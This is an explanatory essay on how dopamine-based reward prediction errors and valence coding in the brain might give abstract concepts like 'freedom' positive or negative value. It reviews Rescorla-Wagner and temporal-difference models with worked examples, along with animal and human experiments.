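# How reward learning in the brain gives abstract concepts positive and negative value

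## Valence, reward, value and the brain regions involved

In reward learning, animals and people come to treat things as good or bad because of what has followed those things in the past. The best-understood cases involve food, drink, money and pain. People also like and dislike abstract things, such as ideas, and it is an open question how far reward learning explains this.

A person who likes the word "freedom" might read it on a leaflet, feel a small lift, and go to a demonstration on Saturday instead of staying at home. Newborns don't respond to the word, and someone who speaks no English would hear only a noise, so the word and the idea behind it must have come to influence her behaviour during her life. To explain this by reward learning, we need a teaching signal that registers when things go better or worse than expected and changes what the brain has stored. We also need a representation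 that the stored value can attach to, meaning a pattern of brain activity that occurs both when she reads the word and when she hears that a prisoner has gone home. Finally, we need a route from value to behaviour, because many people approve of freedom but never demonstrate for it.

### Three senses of valence

Valence is whether a brain evaluates a stimulus, thought or situation as positive or negative, and how strongly. Researchers also use the word in narrower senses, and something that is positive in one sense may not be positive in another.

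Valence can mean felt pleasantness. The psychologist Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues published the standard English word norms in 2013, covering 13,915 words. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reprints the instructions, which asked people to rate how they felt while reading each word, from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy). A valence score for "freedom" in such a list is an average of reported feelings and doesn't show where those feelings came from or whether anyone would act on them.

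Valence can also mean motivational pull, the urge to move towards a thing or away from it. *Psychophysiology of positive and negative emotions*, a dataset of 1,157 cases, treats pull and pleasantness as separate dimensions, which participants rated in different studies. A third meaning is a position on a common scale, which lets someone compare things as different as a hot meal and an afternoon at a demonstration.

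In *On Valence* (2023), the philosopher Peter Carruthers gives the most detailed account of how these senses differ. In his view, an emotion or a felt desire starts with an appraisal, a quick and often unconscious assessment of whether something is good or bad for the creature. When a bear approaches, the appraisal speeds up the heart, starts a motor plan for running or freezing, and at the same time produces a negative valence signal. The appraisal causes both the urge to run and the badness, and neither of these causes the other. Pull and position on the scale can therefore differ, so an animal may work for something without enjoying it, or enjoy something it would not have worked for.

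On this account, valence need not be conscious, so the scale can also operate without feeling. Carruthers describes someone proofreading a dull article who reads the word "island" and suddenly finds himself thinking of tropical fish. The word unconsciously activated memories of a Caribbean holiday, which became conscious only after their positive valence drew attention to them. A later essay, *Pleasure and Desire*, adds the example of signals that deep brain structures receive from the gut when it detects sugar and fat. Carruthers counts these signals as unconscious pleasure.

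Carruthers treats valence as a scale, distinct from both feeling and urge, with three functions. It determines intuitive choices. People imagine the options, respond to each, and generally take the one with the highest valence unless it conflicts with an existing goal. It drives learning, because an outcome with higher valence than expected raises the value stored for outcomes of that kind. It also biases attention, as with the proofreader. Carruthers prefers "common scale" to the usual "common currency" because largely distinct brain networks process good and bad, even though people can trade one off against the other. Beliefs also alter valence. People who expect a wine to taste good enjoy it more, and a jump from an aeroplane is terrifying or thrilling depending on whether the jumper believes the parachute will work.

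Philosophers disagree about what a valence signal is. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward hold that it is a command about one's own experience, "more of this!" or "less of this!". Carruthers holds that it represents how good or bad something is for the organism, roughly and without words, much as we can see at a glance about how many birds are in a flock. If valence is a command about experience and underlies all decisions, then the woman with the leaflet marches to have a certain kind of experience. On Carruthers's view, she marches because freedom seems good to her.

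Carruthers has two main empirical arguments against the view that valence is a command. First, people stare at gruesome accidents, which is odd if the experience carries the command "less of this!". Second, valence signals appear in the orbitofrontal cortex and connected regions, whereas a command should be found near the areas that plan movement. Neither argument is decisive, because a defender of the command view could say that curiosity about the accident has its own positive valence, and could deny that such an unspecific instruction belongs near the motor areas. Carruthers grants that defenders can describe all of reward learning in terms of commands, but he thinks the commands add nothing to the explanation. Researchers can continue experiments on reward without settling this question.

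### Reward, value, state and concept

A primary reward is an outcome that is rewarding without prior learning, such as food when one is hungry. Pain and nausea are primary punishments. Carruthers counts signs of liking or admiration from one's community as primary rewards for humans, and signs of hatred or disrespect as primary punishments. If he is right, concepts like "freedom" are more closely connected to primary reward than they first appear, because people often win or lose approval by what they say about them.

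Secondary rewards and punishments acquire their value through learning, by occurring together with primary ones or predicting them. Money is a familiar secondary reward. One episode can be enough for this learning to happen. For example, someone who eats chicken salad and wakes up vomiting may be unable to eat chicken for weeks.

Value is a learned estimate of how much reward or punishment will follow from a state or an action. In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the value of a state *s* is the expected sum of later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

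V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. Value is therefore a prediction of future reward, and it can be wrong. Someone about to eat an apple expects some level of pleasure from it, and if the apple is better than expected, the stored value of eating apples goes up a little.

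A state is the situation as the learner represents it, so two people in the same room can be in different states. If one sees a man handing out paper and the other sees a campaigner for free speech, only the second has the concept of free speech in mind, so that a value could attach to it.

A concept is a mental representation that groups many instances together, so that what a person learns about one can apply to the rest. According to *Abstract concepts and emotion* (Winter, 2023), most researchers call a concept abstract if it does not apply to physical objects that people can perceive with the senses. Examples include "freedom" and "democracy". Psychologists measure abstractness by asking people to rate how concrete words are on a five-point scale. In the ratings used in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025), "bicycle" scores 4.89 and "justice" scores 1.45.

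Abstractness alone does not explain why "freedom" has a valence, since "ratio" is also abstract but evokes little feeling in most people. Winter used word ratings from ten languages to test the idea that abstract words are emotional by nature, with feeling taking the place of sights and sounds. Strongly positive and strongly negative words tended to be more abstract, except in Mandarin and Cantonese, but valence accounted for only about 13% of the variation in concreteness. He concludes that the pattern comes from a small subset of abstract concepts, and it reversed when he measured abstractness without concreteness ratings.

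### Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning

In Pavlovian conditioning, a stimulus that means nothing to an animal regularly comes just before something that matters to it. For example, a dog hears a tone before getting food, and after some repetitions it salivates at the tone. The food arrives whatever the dog does. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* explains that closeness in time is not enough for this learning, because the animal learns nothing new from a reward it already expects. Researchers usually assume that the salivation reflects the value the tone has acquired, but Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that the standard learning algorithm does not itself specify what drives the response.

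In instrumental conditioning, the reward depends on what the animal does. A rat that gets a pellet for pressing a lever presses it more often, and one that gets a shock stops. The action acquires value in a given situation, and with enough repetition it can become a habit. Both Pavlovian and instrumental learning could help give the word "freedom" its value. A child who hears the word every year at a holiday with fireworks and cake learns through something like Pavlovian conditioning. If a student wins applause for a speech defending freedom, the learning is instrumental. These examples are illustrations, and nobody has traced a person's liking for the word to such episodes.

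### The brain regions

Most of the dopamine neurons involved in reward are in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their brief bursts and pauses in firing track the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Many of their fibres end in the striatum, a large structure deep in each hemisphere that receives input from most of the cortex and helps select actions. Its upper part consists of the caudate and putamen, and its lower part includes the nucleus accumbens.

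The amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster in the temporal lobe, links stimuli to threat and reward. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors and regulates bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, which is one reason the same food is worth more before dinner than after it. The hippocampus stores memories of events and places, and also contributes to reward expectations. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) indicates that dopamine neurons in rats without a hippocampus are less sensitive than normal to what the animal should expect.

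The orbitofrontal cortex lies on the underside of the frontal lobe, just above the eyes, and its activity reflects how good or bad particular outcomes are. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), next to it near the midline, tracks the subjective value of many kinds of things. Carruthers interprets the neuroscience as showing that the vmPFC combines an outcome's worth with its likelihood and the effort it would require. He warns that assigning functions to brain regions in this way is a huge simplification.

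### What the measuring methods can show

Single-cell recording uses a fine electrode next to a neuron to pick up each of its impulses, to the millisecond. It gives the most direct evidence about what individual cells respond to, but it cannot by itself establish that their firing causes anything. Nearly all of this evidence comes from animals, though surgeons have occasionally made such recordings in people, for instance in the substantia nigra of Parkinson's patients who played a gambling game during an operation. The recordings also show that cells differ in how they respond. In the rat experiment just mentioned, 13 of 44 dopamine neurons from normal animals changed their firing significantly when reward was better than expected, and 7 did when it was worse, although the firing of the population as a whole shifted in both directions.

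In **optogenetics**, researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then switch those neurons on or off with light through an optical fibre. Studies of reward use this in animals to test what the neurons cause. A positive result is easy to over-read, because a circuit can make an animal approach something without containing any general signal for "good". Mohanta and Tye (2025), in *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence*, set a minimum standard for saying that a neuron codes valence. The neuron must respond differently to good and bad stimuli, and the difference must not come from their sensory features, such as taste versus smell. They cite a study of the cortical amygdala in which light stimulation strongly changed approach and avoidance, but the cells did not meet this kind of standard because they kept different odours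 separate and linked each to its own response.

**Functional MRI (fMRI).** This is the main method for studying healthy people, and the only one here that can readily scan a person's whole brain while they think about an abstract concept such as justice. It detects changes in blood oxygen with a resolution of roughly half a second to three seconds and two to three millimetres, according to *Magnetic resonance imaging of the dopamine system in schizophrenia*. A cube of tissue that size contains a great many neurons of different types.

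A blood-flow signal in the striatum is not a measurement of dopamine, though popular accounts often treat it as one. *BOLD and its connection to dopamine release in human striatum* (Lohrenz, Kishida and Montague, 2016) compared the two. Fifty-four volunteers played an investment game in a scanner, and 17 Parkinson's patients played almost the same game during surgery with a dopamine sensor in the striatum. The blood-flow signal was higher after the market rose than after it fell, while dopamine was lower. The dopamine response to better-than-expected results also reversed direction between small and large bets, but the blood-flow response did not. Some of the mismatch may arise because the two signals were measured in different people and Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine system.

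Experiments in rats suggest a physical reason to expect a mismatch anyway, since the blood signal in the striatum can weaken while neural activity there increases. Cerri, Albaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct neurochemical influences on fMRI response polarity in the striatum*, used light to stimulate neurons in the striatum or regions that feed into it. Blood volume in the striatum fell, even where recordings showed its neurons firing more. Drugs that block opioid receptors made this fall smaller, which suggests that the brain's own opioids narrow the blood vessels. When the team stimulated dopamine neurons instead, firing and blood volume in the striatum both rose.

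The human scanning results are still useful. Other researchers have combined fMRI with positron emission tomography, which uses a radioactive tracer to estimate dopamine release, though slowly. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* describes one such study, in which the two measures correlated across the reward circuit. A striatal blood signal that behaves like a prediction error is reasonable evidence that the region is processing one, but the signal alone doesn't identify which chemical carries it.

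Researchers can test whether dopamine matters for a task by comparing a drug that raises or blocks dopamine's effects with a placebo. Diederen, Ziauddeen and colleagues (2017) combined this method with fMRI in *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*. But a pill acts on the whole brain for hours, whereas the natural dopamine signal lasts a fraction of a second in particular places. Dopamine also affects blood vessels, so a drug can change the scan without changing the computation researchers want to study.

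Electrochemical recording is the closest that anyone has come to directly measuring dopamine release in the human striatum. While surgeons are placing electrodes to treat a movement disorder, they can briefly insert a carbon fibre, vary its voltage, and estimate the local dopamine level from the current about ten times a second. Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*, used this method while three patients learned which choices won or lost a dollar. The patients had essential tremor, a condition that doctors do not think involves the dopamine system. Studies of this kind include very few patients, the surgical plan limits where the fibre can go, and the concentrations are estimates from a statistical model trained on electrodes in laboratory solutions.

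A newer technique measures dopamine without surgery. Sands, Batten and colleagues recorded fast dopamine changes in the lining of the nose while healthy people learned about sips of liquid in one task and money in another (*Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, 2026). As learning went on, the dopamine peaks moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it, as they do in the midbrain of monkeys. These recordings can stand in for recordings from the striatum only if dopamine rises and falls together in the two places.

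## How dopamine signals reward prediction errors

### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

An animal can learn nothing about a cue that repeatedly comes before a reward if another cue already predicts that reward. The psychologist Leon Kamin showed this in rats in the late 1960s, and *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a simple version. A light comes on before food until the rat expects food whenever it sees the light. The experimenter then adds a sound, so that both cues come before the same food. When the rat later hears the sound alone, it behaves as though the sound predicts nothing. Psychologists call this blocking, because what the rat learned about the light prevents it from learning about the sound.

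Blocking disappears if the food becomes surprising again. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) explain in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that animals do learn about the added cue if the experimenter changes the reward's size or sensory properties.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a rule. In its simplest form, every cue present on a trial changes its value by

ΔV = α(r − ΣV)

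Here r is the reward, ΣV is the sum of the values of all the cues present, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket contains the prediction error. (Rescorla and Wagner wrote of "associative strength" instead of value, and added terms for how noticeable the cue and the reward are.)

Suppose the reward is 1, α is 0.2, and the light starts with a value of 0. On the first trial the error is 1, so the light's value rises by 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8, so the value rises by 0.16 to 0.36. On the third the error is 0.64, and the value reaches 0.488. Each trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and after twenty trials the value is about 0.99. If the sound is then presented with the light, the two together predict 0.99 and the error is 0.01. The sound's value therefore rises by only 0.002, an effect called blocking.

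A child might hear the word "freedom" every year at a holiday with fireworks and cake. If the fireworks and cake already lead her to expect a good time, there will be little prediction error, and the word will gain little value, assuming that words follow the same rule as lights and tones. How often a word is paired with pleasant things would then be a poor guide to how much value it acquires.

Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats a trial as a single moment, so it cannot explain how an animal learns to predict when the food will come. It also doesn't explain second-order conditioning, in which a cue gains value by coming before another cue that already has value.

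### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto addressed both problems in the 1980s with temporal-difference learning, which updates values from one moment to the next:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

V(state) ← V(state) + αδ

The first line defines the prediction error, δ. The reward just received plus the discounted value of the state just entered gives a new estimate of the previous state's value, and δ is this new estimate minus the old one. The second line moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new one. Because the value of the new state serves as an estimate of later rewards, the learner can update its prediction without waiting for all of those rewards and remembering which predictions to correct.

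A prediction error can therefore occur even when r is zero. When someone opens a letter and finds a job offer, she has not yet been paid, but the value of her situation has jumped, so δ is large and positive. News, money or a word could produce a prediction error in the same way, without any food or pain.

Take a tone, then a short silent gap, then a drop of juice worth 1. Set α to 0.2 again, and γ to 1 so that delay doesn't matter. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so the state before it keeps a value of about 0. The errors at each moment are:

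| Trial | Tone starts | Gap starts | Juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

On the first trial, only the juice is a surprise, and the gap acquires a value of 0.2. On the second trial, the value rises from 0 to 0.2 between the tone and the gap. This rise is a small positive error, so the tone gains 0.04. The gap's value follows the same sequence as the light's in the earlier example (0.2, 0.36, 0.488), and the tone's value lags behind it. By the twentieth trial, nearly all the error occurs when the tone starts, because nothing predicts the tone. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error when it was due is close to −1.

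If γ were 0.9 instead of 1, the gap would still reach a value of 1, but the tone would reach only 0.9. A cue many steps before the reward would have a much lower value.

### Recordings from dopamine neurons

Schultz and colleagues compared these errors with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received fruit juice. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the burst followed the light. The juice no longer affected firing. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, and no other event marked it.

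These responses appeared in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. A morsel of apple and a drop of juice produced similar bursts, which suggests that the signal reflects how good an event is compared with expectation, not which reward it is. A puff of air to the hand produced no burst. New stimuli caused bursts for the first few presentations, even when they predicted nothing.

Changing when the juice arrives is a stricter test of whether dopamine neurons signal prediction errors. When juice came half a second earlier or later than the monkey had learned to expect, the neurons again fired a burst when it arrived. If it came late, their firing also dipped at the usual time. Neurons that responded simply to juice, or to any cue associated with juice, would not behave like this.

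To reproduce the timing, Schultz and colleagues assumed that a light sets off a series of internal signals in the brain, one for each later time step, and their model gives each signal its own adjustable value. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over time. Much of the later argument about dopamine concerns this assumption, because the prediction error depends on which states the learner distinguishes.

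Other laboratories have since found the same pattern in other species. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) measured activity in the dopamine fibres of mice as they learned to expect water after an odour. Over five sessions, the fibres' response to the water shrank and their response to the odour grew.

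### How one signal could change the right synapses

A prediction error is a single number, and dopamine neurons broadcast something like it to a very large number of synapses, the junctions between neurons. If it changed all of them equally, an unexpected treat would raise the value of everything the animal had ever learned about. The rule that Schultz and colleagues used avoids this by multiplying the error by the activity of each input:

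Δw = α × x × δ

Here w is the strength of a synapse, and x is 1 if its input is active and 0 if it is silent. If the input is silent, the synapse's strength doesn't change, however large the error.

The anatomy of the striatum suits such a rule. Its neurons are covered in small knobs called spines, where fibres from the cortex deliver information about the current situation. Dopamine fibres contact the same spines, so a single spine could combine the two signals. By 1997 there was some evidence that pulses of dopamine change the strength of synapses in the striatum.

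Rewards often arrive after the cue has gone, when its input may be inactive again. The model handles this by keeping some internal trace of the cue active. Alternatively, an active synapse could keep a temporary chemical mark, which reinforcement learning researchers call an eligibility trace. The x in the rule then becomes a quantity that jumps when the input is active and fades afterwards. If the mark halved every second, a dopamine burst two seconds after the cue would change the synapse by a quarter as much as an immediate burst.

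This partly solves credit assignment, the problem of deciding which active representations should change. Suppose a student wins unexpected applause for a speech about freedom. Her representation of freedom is active, but so are those of the faces in the front row, the warmth of the hall and the joke she opened with. A broadcast error would raise the value of all of them. Over several speeches, the hall and the faces change. Those that appear without applause lose value, while whatever reliably precedes applause keeps it. If the joke always gets the applause, it may block learning about the idea of freedom.

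The rule also implies that a concept's value can change only while the concept is active or very soon afterward. A good outcome that depends on free speech would not raise the value of "freedom" for someone who never thinks of the connection. Even a correctly timed signal can produce the wrong behavior if it carries no information about the kind of reward. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal guided by such a signal, a single number, might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

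Learning must also assign credit to actions taken long before the outcome. A rat in a maze may take a wrong turn and discover the mistake only at a dead end many steps later. Temporal-difference learning passes value back one step at a time, as in the table, so after enough runs the wrong turn itself produces a negative error.

### Switching the neurons on and off

The monkey recordings alone can't show whether dopamine bursts cause learning or are a by-product of it, but stimulation experiments show that dopamine reinforces behaviour. Mice will press a lever to have light stimulate their dopamine neurons, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a 2023 review, notes that some keep pressing even when the stimulation comes with a foot shock. Dopamine would have this effect whether it signalled reward or reward prediction error.

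Blocking separates reward from prediction error because the reward arrives without an error. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) first trained rats to enter a port for sugar water while a sound played. Then for four days they added a flashing light to the sound. In some rats, they used optogenetics to stimulate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area for one second each time the sugar water arrived. The next day, they presented the flashing light alone.

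On the first test trial, the stimulated rats spent more time in the port during the light cue than either of two comparison groups. One group lacked the gene that makes the neurons sensitive to light. The other had the gene and received the same stimulation, but between trials instead of with the sugar. Dopamine therefore had to arrive with the reward to restore learning. The effect was fairly fragile, though. Over all three test trials, the difference between groups just missed statistical significance.

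The same team tested the effect of a disappointing reward by replacing the sugar water with plain water or withholding it. They stimulated the dopamine neurons at the moment when firing would normally dip. The stimulated rats kept visiting the port for longer, and some of the difference remained a day later without further stimulation. Their visits still fell below the original level, perhaps because the artificial burst did not fully cancel the dip or because other circuits also suppress behaviour that is no longer rewarded.

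Stimulation does not seem to have worked by making the sugar more enjoyable, which would also have created a surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues paired stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water, the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. The rats also did not spend more time at the port before the cue, as they should have if they had grown fond of the port itself.

Chang, Esber and colleagues (2016), in *Brief optogenetic inhibition of dopamine neurons mimics endogenous negative reward prediction errors*, tested whether pauses in dopamine firing can act as negative prediction errors. They reasoned that if only bursts of firing affected learning, dopamine might signal novelty or importance, which both tend to accompany surprise. They adapted a task called over-expectation. In the usual version, an animal learns that each of two cues predicts one reward, and then receives only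 one reward when the cues appear together. The predictions sum to 2 but the reward is 1, so the error is −1 and both cues lose value, even though food has followed them every time. Chang and colleagues found that a brief pause in dopamine firing at the time of reward was enough to produce the effects of such an error in rats.

*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw one picture that led to juice and another that led to the same juice plus stimulation of dopamine neurons. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys preferred the second picture, and their dopamine neurons responded to it more strongly.

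These experiments do not establish what the animals learned. A rat might go to the port during the flashing light because the light has become good in itself, or because the light now makes it expect sugar water. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments that favour the second explanation. Cues that came before dopamine stimulation became linked to the events that followed, including events with no value of their own, but the cues did not acquire value themselves. If this holds generally, dopamine helps animals learn what leads to what, and some of a cue's value comes from the outcome it leads them to expect.

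### Evidence from people

In a 2006 experiment by Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues, healthy volunteers learned which symbols tended to win or lose money. Thirteen took L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and thirteen took haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. The L-dopa group learned better from gains than the haloperidol group, and their striatal blood-flow signal differed more between positive and negative prediction errors.

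Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023), in *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, tried to replicate the part of the experiment that involved gains. Thirty-one men each took L-dopa, haloperidol and a placebo on separate days, and learned to choose between symbols that paid off 80% or 20% of the time. L-dopa did not improve their choices. They chose the better symbol about 87% of the time on the placebo and 84% on either drug, and these differences were too small to be reliable. A prediction error signal appeared in the striatum, but it was no stronger on L-dopa.

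Chakroun and colleagues think their result most likely differed from the original because they left out the symbols that lost money. In the original experiment, volunteers could expect to break even at first, so any gain was better than expected. When no symbol loses money, people soon expect to win, and their early prediction errors are a mixture of positive and negative. Their study also used a simpler task and somewhat higher doses, and the original groups were small enough that the first result could have been a false positive.

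Their discussion of haloperidol also raises a problem for the original interpretation. At low doses, the drug seems to block mainly the receptors that dopamine neurons use to limit their own dopamine release, so it may increase dopamine in the striatum. Pessiglione's group gave half of Chakroun's dose and assumed that it reduced dopamine. If it increased dopamine instead, the two original groups differed in a way that nobody intended.

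Both drugs did consistently lead the men in the 2023 experiment to choose on less evidence, according to a model of their choices and reaction times. Dopamine can evidently affect decisions without changing what people learn, so better performance on a dopamine drug is weak evidence about prediction errors. Overall, the drug studies give little support to the claim that raising dopamine makes healthy people learn faster from reward. They provide less evidence about the effects of brief natural bursts of dopamine.

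In a 2016 study, Kenneth Kishida and colleagues directly recorded dopamine release in the striatum of 17 people with Parkinson's disease as they played the investment game described in the previous section. The dopamine signal combined the ordinary prediction error, about what the players had won or lost, with a second error about what they would have won or lost with a different bet. This would explain the reversal between small and large bets. When the market rises, a player who bet little makes a profit but could have made a much larger one, and the missed profit can outweigh the actual one.

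Dudhabhate and Costa count this study among those that extended the prediction error finding to new species, although the signal was more complicated than in monkeys. In 2023, Sands and colleagues recorded prediction errors for both gains and losses in three patients with tremor. The human recordings are few, but they make it likely that dopamine carries prediction errors in people too, including errors about money, which is a more abstract reward than food.

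### Ramps, and neurons that differ

In 2013, researchers found that dopamine in the striatum rose steadily as rats approached a reward they fully expected. If dopamine signaled only reward prediction errors, it should have stayed flat, because nothing about the approach was surprising. Some researchers concluded that dopamine also signals value, or motivation to keep going.

The psychologist Samuel Gershman showed in 2014 that temporal-difference errors can produce a ramp if value rises steeply enough near the goal. If γ is 0.9 and three successive positions have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, each step gives an error of 0, since 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 and 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. If the way the animal represents distance bends the value curve so that the values are 0.5, 0.7 and 1, the errors grow from 0.13 to 0.2 as the reward gets closer. A learner with a separate adjustable value for every position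 would gradually remove these errors, so the explanation depends on a coarser representation of distance.

Gershman's explanation leaves the learning rule intact, but it shows that ramps alone cannot show whether dopamine signals error or value. In the continuing debate about ramps, *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* starts from a rival theory of learning and links them to how events are spaced in time.

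Dopamine neurons also differ from one another more than the original account suggested. Their genetic profiles vary with where their fibres go, and some respond to movement or to the animal's recent history of rewards. Dudhabhate and Costa conclude that the prediction error pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the lower striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. They add that dopamine mostly matches the simple model in tasks that model can solve, and departs from it when animals do something more complex. The early recordings may therefore have matched the model so well partly because of the tasks researchers chose.

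Several groups have proposed in response that different neurons carry errors for different features of a situation, each with its own value estimate. This arrangement would help with credit assignment, because fewer synapses would share the same signal. The proposal also makes the theory harder to refute, because a neuron whose firing does not match one error may match another.

Differences in learning rates can explain some of the variation. Standard temporal-difference learning uses the same rate for positive and negative errors. Suppose instead that a neuron's value estimate rises at rate α⁺ after positive errors and falls at rate α⁻ after negative ones, and that a reward of 1 arrives half the time. With equal rates, the estimate settles around 0.5. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, it settles around 0.75, where negative errors are three times as large as positive ones and so balance the faster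 learning from positive errors. If α⁻ is three times α⁺, it settles around 0.25. A population of neurons with many different ratios would represent the whole spread of possible rewards and not just the average, which researchers call distributional coding.

Will Dabney and colleagues found signs of distributional coding in dopamine neurons from mice that received unpredictable amounts of juice, as *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes. Some neurons responded more steeply to better-than-expected amounts and others to worse-than-expected ones. The first kind also needed a larger drop of juice before they fired above their normal rate, as expected if their reward estimates were optimistic. From the responses of the whole group, Dabney's team could reconstruct roughly which amounts the mice had received.

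Distributional coding extends the prediction error account more than it challenges it. It would let the brain distinguish a safe, moderately good prospect from a gamble with the same average. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that depression mainly silences the optimistic neurons, leaving the rest to produce pessimistic values, but they call this selective loss the most speculative part of their theory.

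### Learning backwards from the reward

A more basic objection concerns the direction of learning. In temporal-difference learning, an animal predicts what will follow when a cue appears. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged this in 2022, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), an animal that gets a reward looks back at what came before it to work out causes, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

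Looking forward from a cue and looking back from a reward can give very different results. If food follows every tone but most food comes without a tone, the tone perfectly predicts food, but an animal looking back from the food will seldom find a tone before it. Jeong's team argued that their model explained dopamine signals in mice that temporal-difference learning could not, including those in experiments that weaken the link between cue and reward by adding extra rewards.

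Qian and colleagues tested the two accounts with that kind of experiment. Thirty mice learned that water followed one odour 75% of the time. For one group, the researchers then replaced the trials without odour with trials in which water usually came without an odour. A second group got the same extra water, but after a new odour. In both groups, half of all rewards now came after the original odour. A backward-looking measure of how odour and water go together is therefore the same for both groups. So is the usual forward-looking measure, which is the difference between the chance of water with the odour and without it.

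Mice that received unannounced water licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. Those that received announced water kept licking as before, and their dopamine response fell only a little. The recordings came from eight mice in the first group and five in the second.

Temporal-difference learning explains this by the value of waiting between trials. When the odour appears, the prediction error is the value of smelling it minus the value of the moment before. If water can arrive at any time, waiting already has a fairly high value, so the odour is less of an improvement. If a new odour always announces the extra water, no water comes until an odour appears, so the value of waiting rises less.

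The simplest version of the model, which gives the wait no value, failed this test, as did one in which the mice could time the wait perfectly. In the best version, a mouse's belief that the next trial is about to start grows stronger as the wait goes on. This version also predicted how the mice would stop licking after an odour that meant no water and then gradually start again.

Qian and colleagues designed this set of states by hand and could have chosen it because it fitted the results. They therefore trained artificial neural networks to predict reward from the odours and water alone, using only temporal-difference errors. The networks reproduced the main results and developed internal states similar to the hand-designed ones. This shows that a learner can discover suitable states, though not that mice do so in the same way.

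*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary published alongside the study, says the results reaffirm the temporal-difference account. The experiment is strong evidence against the backward-looking model in this task, and against any theory in which dopamine simply tracks how often two things occur together, but it doesn't settle the wider dispute. A year later, Dudhabhate and Costa still listed causal inference among the alternatives, along with salience and errors about features other than value. They consider findings on learning without any reward the hardest for the standard account to explain, and expect researchers either to improve the account substantially or to abandon it.

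## How the brain represents good and bad

The sign of a reward prediction error can differ from the valence of the outcome. Suppose a supporter of press freedom expects a court to release ten jailed journalists, and it releases four. The four releases are good news, but less good than she expected, so the error is negative. If a patient expects an injection to hurt badly and it only stings, the sting is still unpleasant, but the error is positive. If pain counts as negative reward, expecting −8 and getting −2 gives an error of +6. An outcome that matches expectations gives an error of zero, however good or bad it is.

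Relief affects dopamine much as reward does. According to *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, dopamine rises when an attempt to avoid harm goes better than expected. *A Transient Dopamine Signal Represents Avoidance Value* tested whether this rise affects behavior in animals that pressed a lever to avoid foot shocks. When the researchers increased dopamine release as the animals succeeded, the animals avoided shocks more often, even though their only gain was the absence of a shock. Dopamine can therefore strengthen the right action in a bad situation, so something else in the brain has to represent how good or bad the outcome itself is.

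### Separating valence from salience

Salience is how strongly something draws attention or prompts action, whether it is good or bad. Juice is both pleasant and salient, so a neuron that fires more for juice than for a neutral tone could be tracking either valence or salience. To find out which, researchers also have to test something unpleasant and salient, such as an electric shock.

In *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009) tested whether neurons in two monkeys tracked value or salience. In some blocks of trials, three pictures meant that apple juice would follow always, half the time or never. In other blocks, three pictures meant the same for a puff of air to the face. The monkeys licked more as juice became more likely and blinked more as the puff did, which showed that they had learned what the pictures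 meant. A neuron that tracks value should fire most for the picture that always meant juice and least for the one that always meant a puff, while a neuron that tracks salience should fire strongly for both and weakly for pictures that meant nothing would follow.

The picture that was always followed by an air puff inhibited 24 of the 103 dopamine neurons, which fits the value pattern, and excited 38, which fits the salience pattern. The other 41 did not respond reliably. The inhibited and excited neurons would have looked much the same in an experiment that used only juice, which helps explain why earlier experiments suggested that dopamine neurons all carry the same signal.

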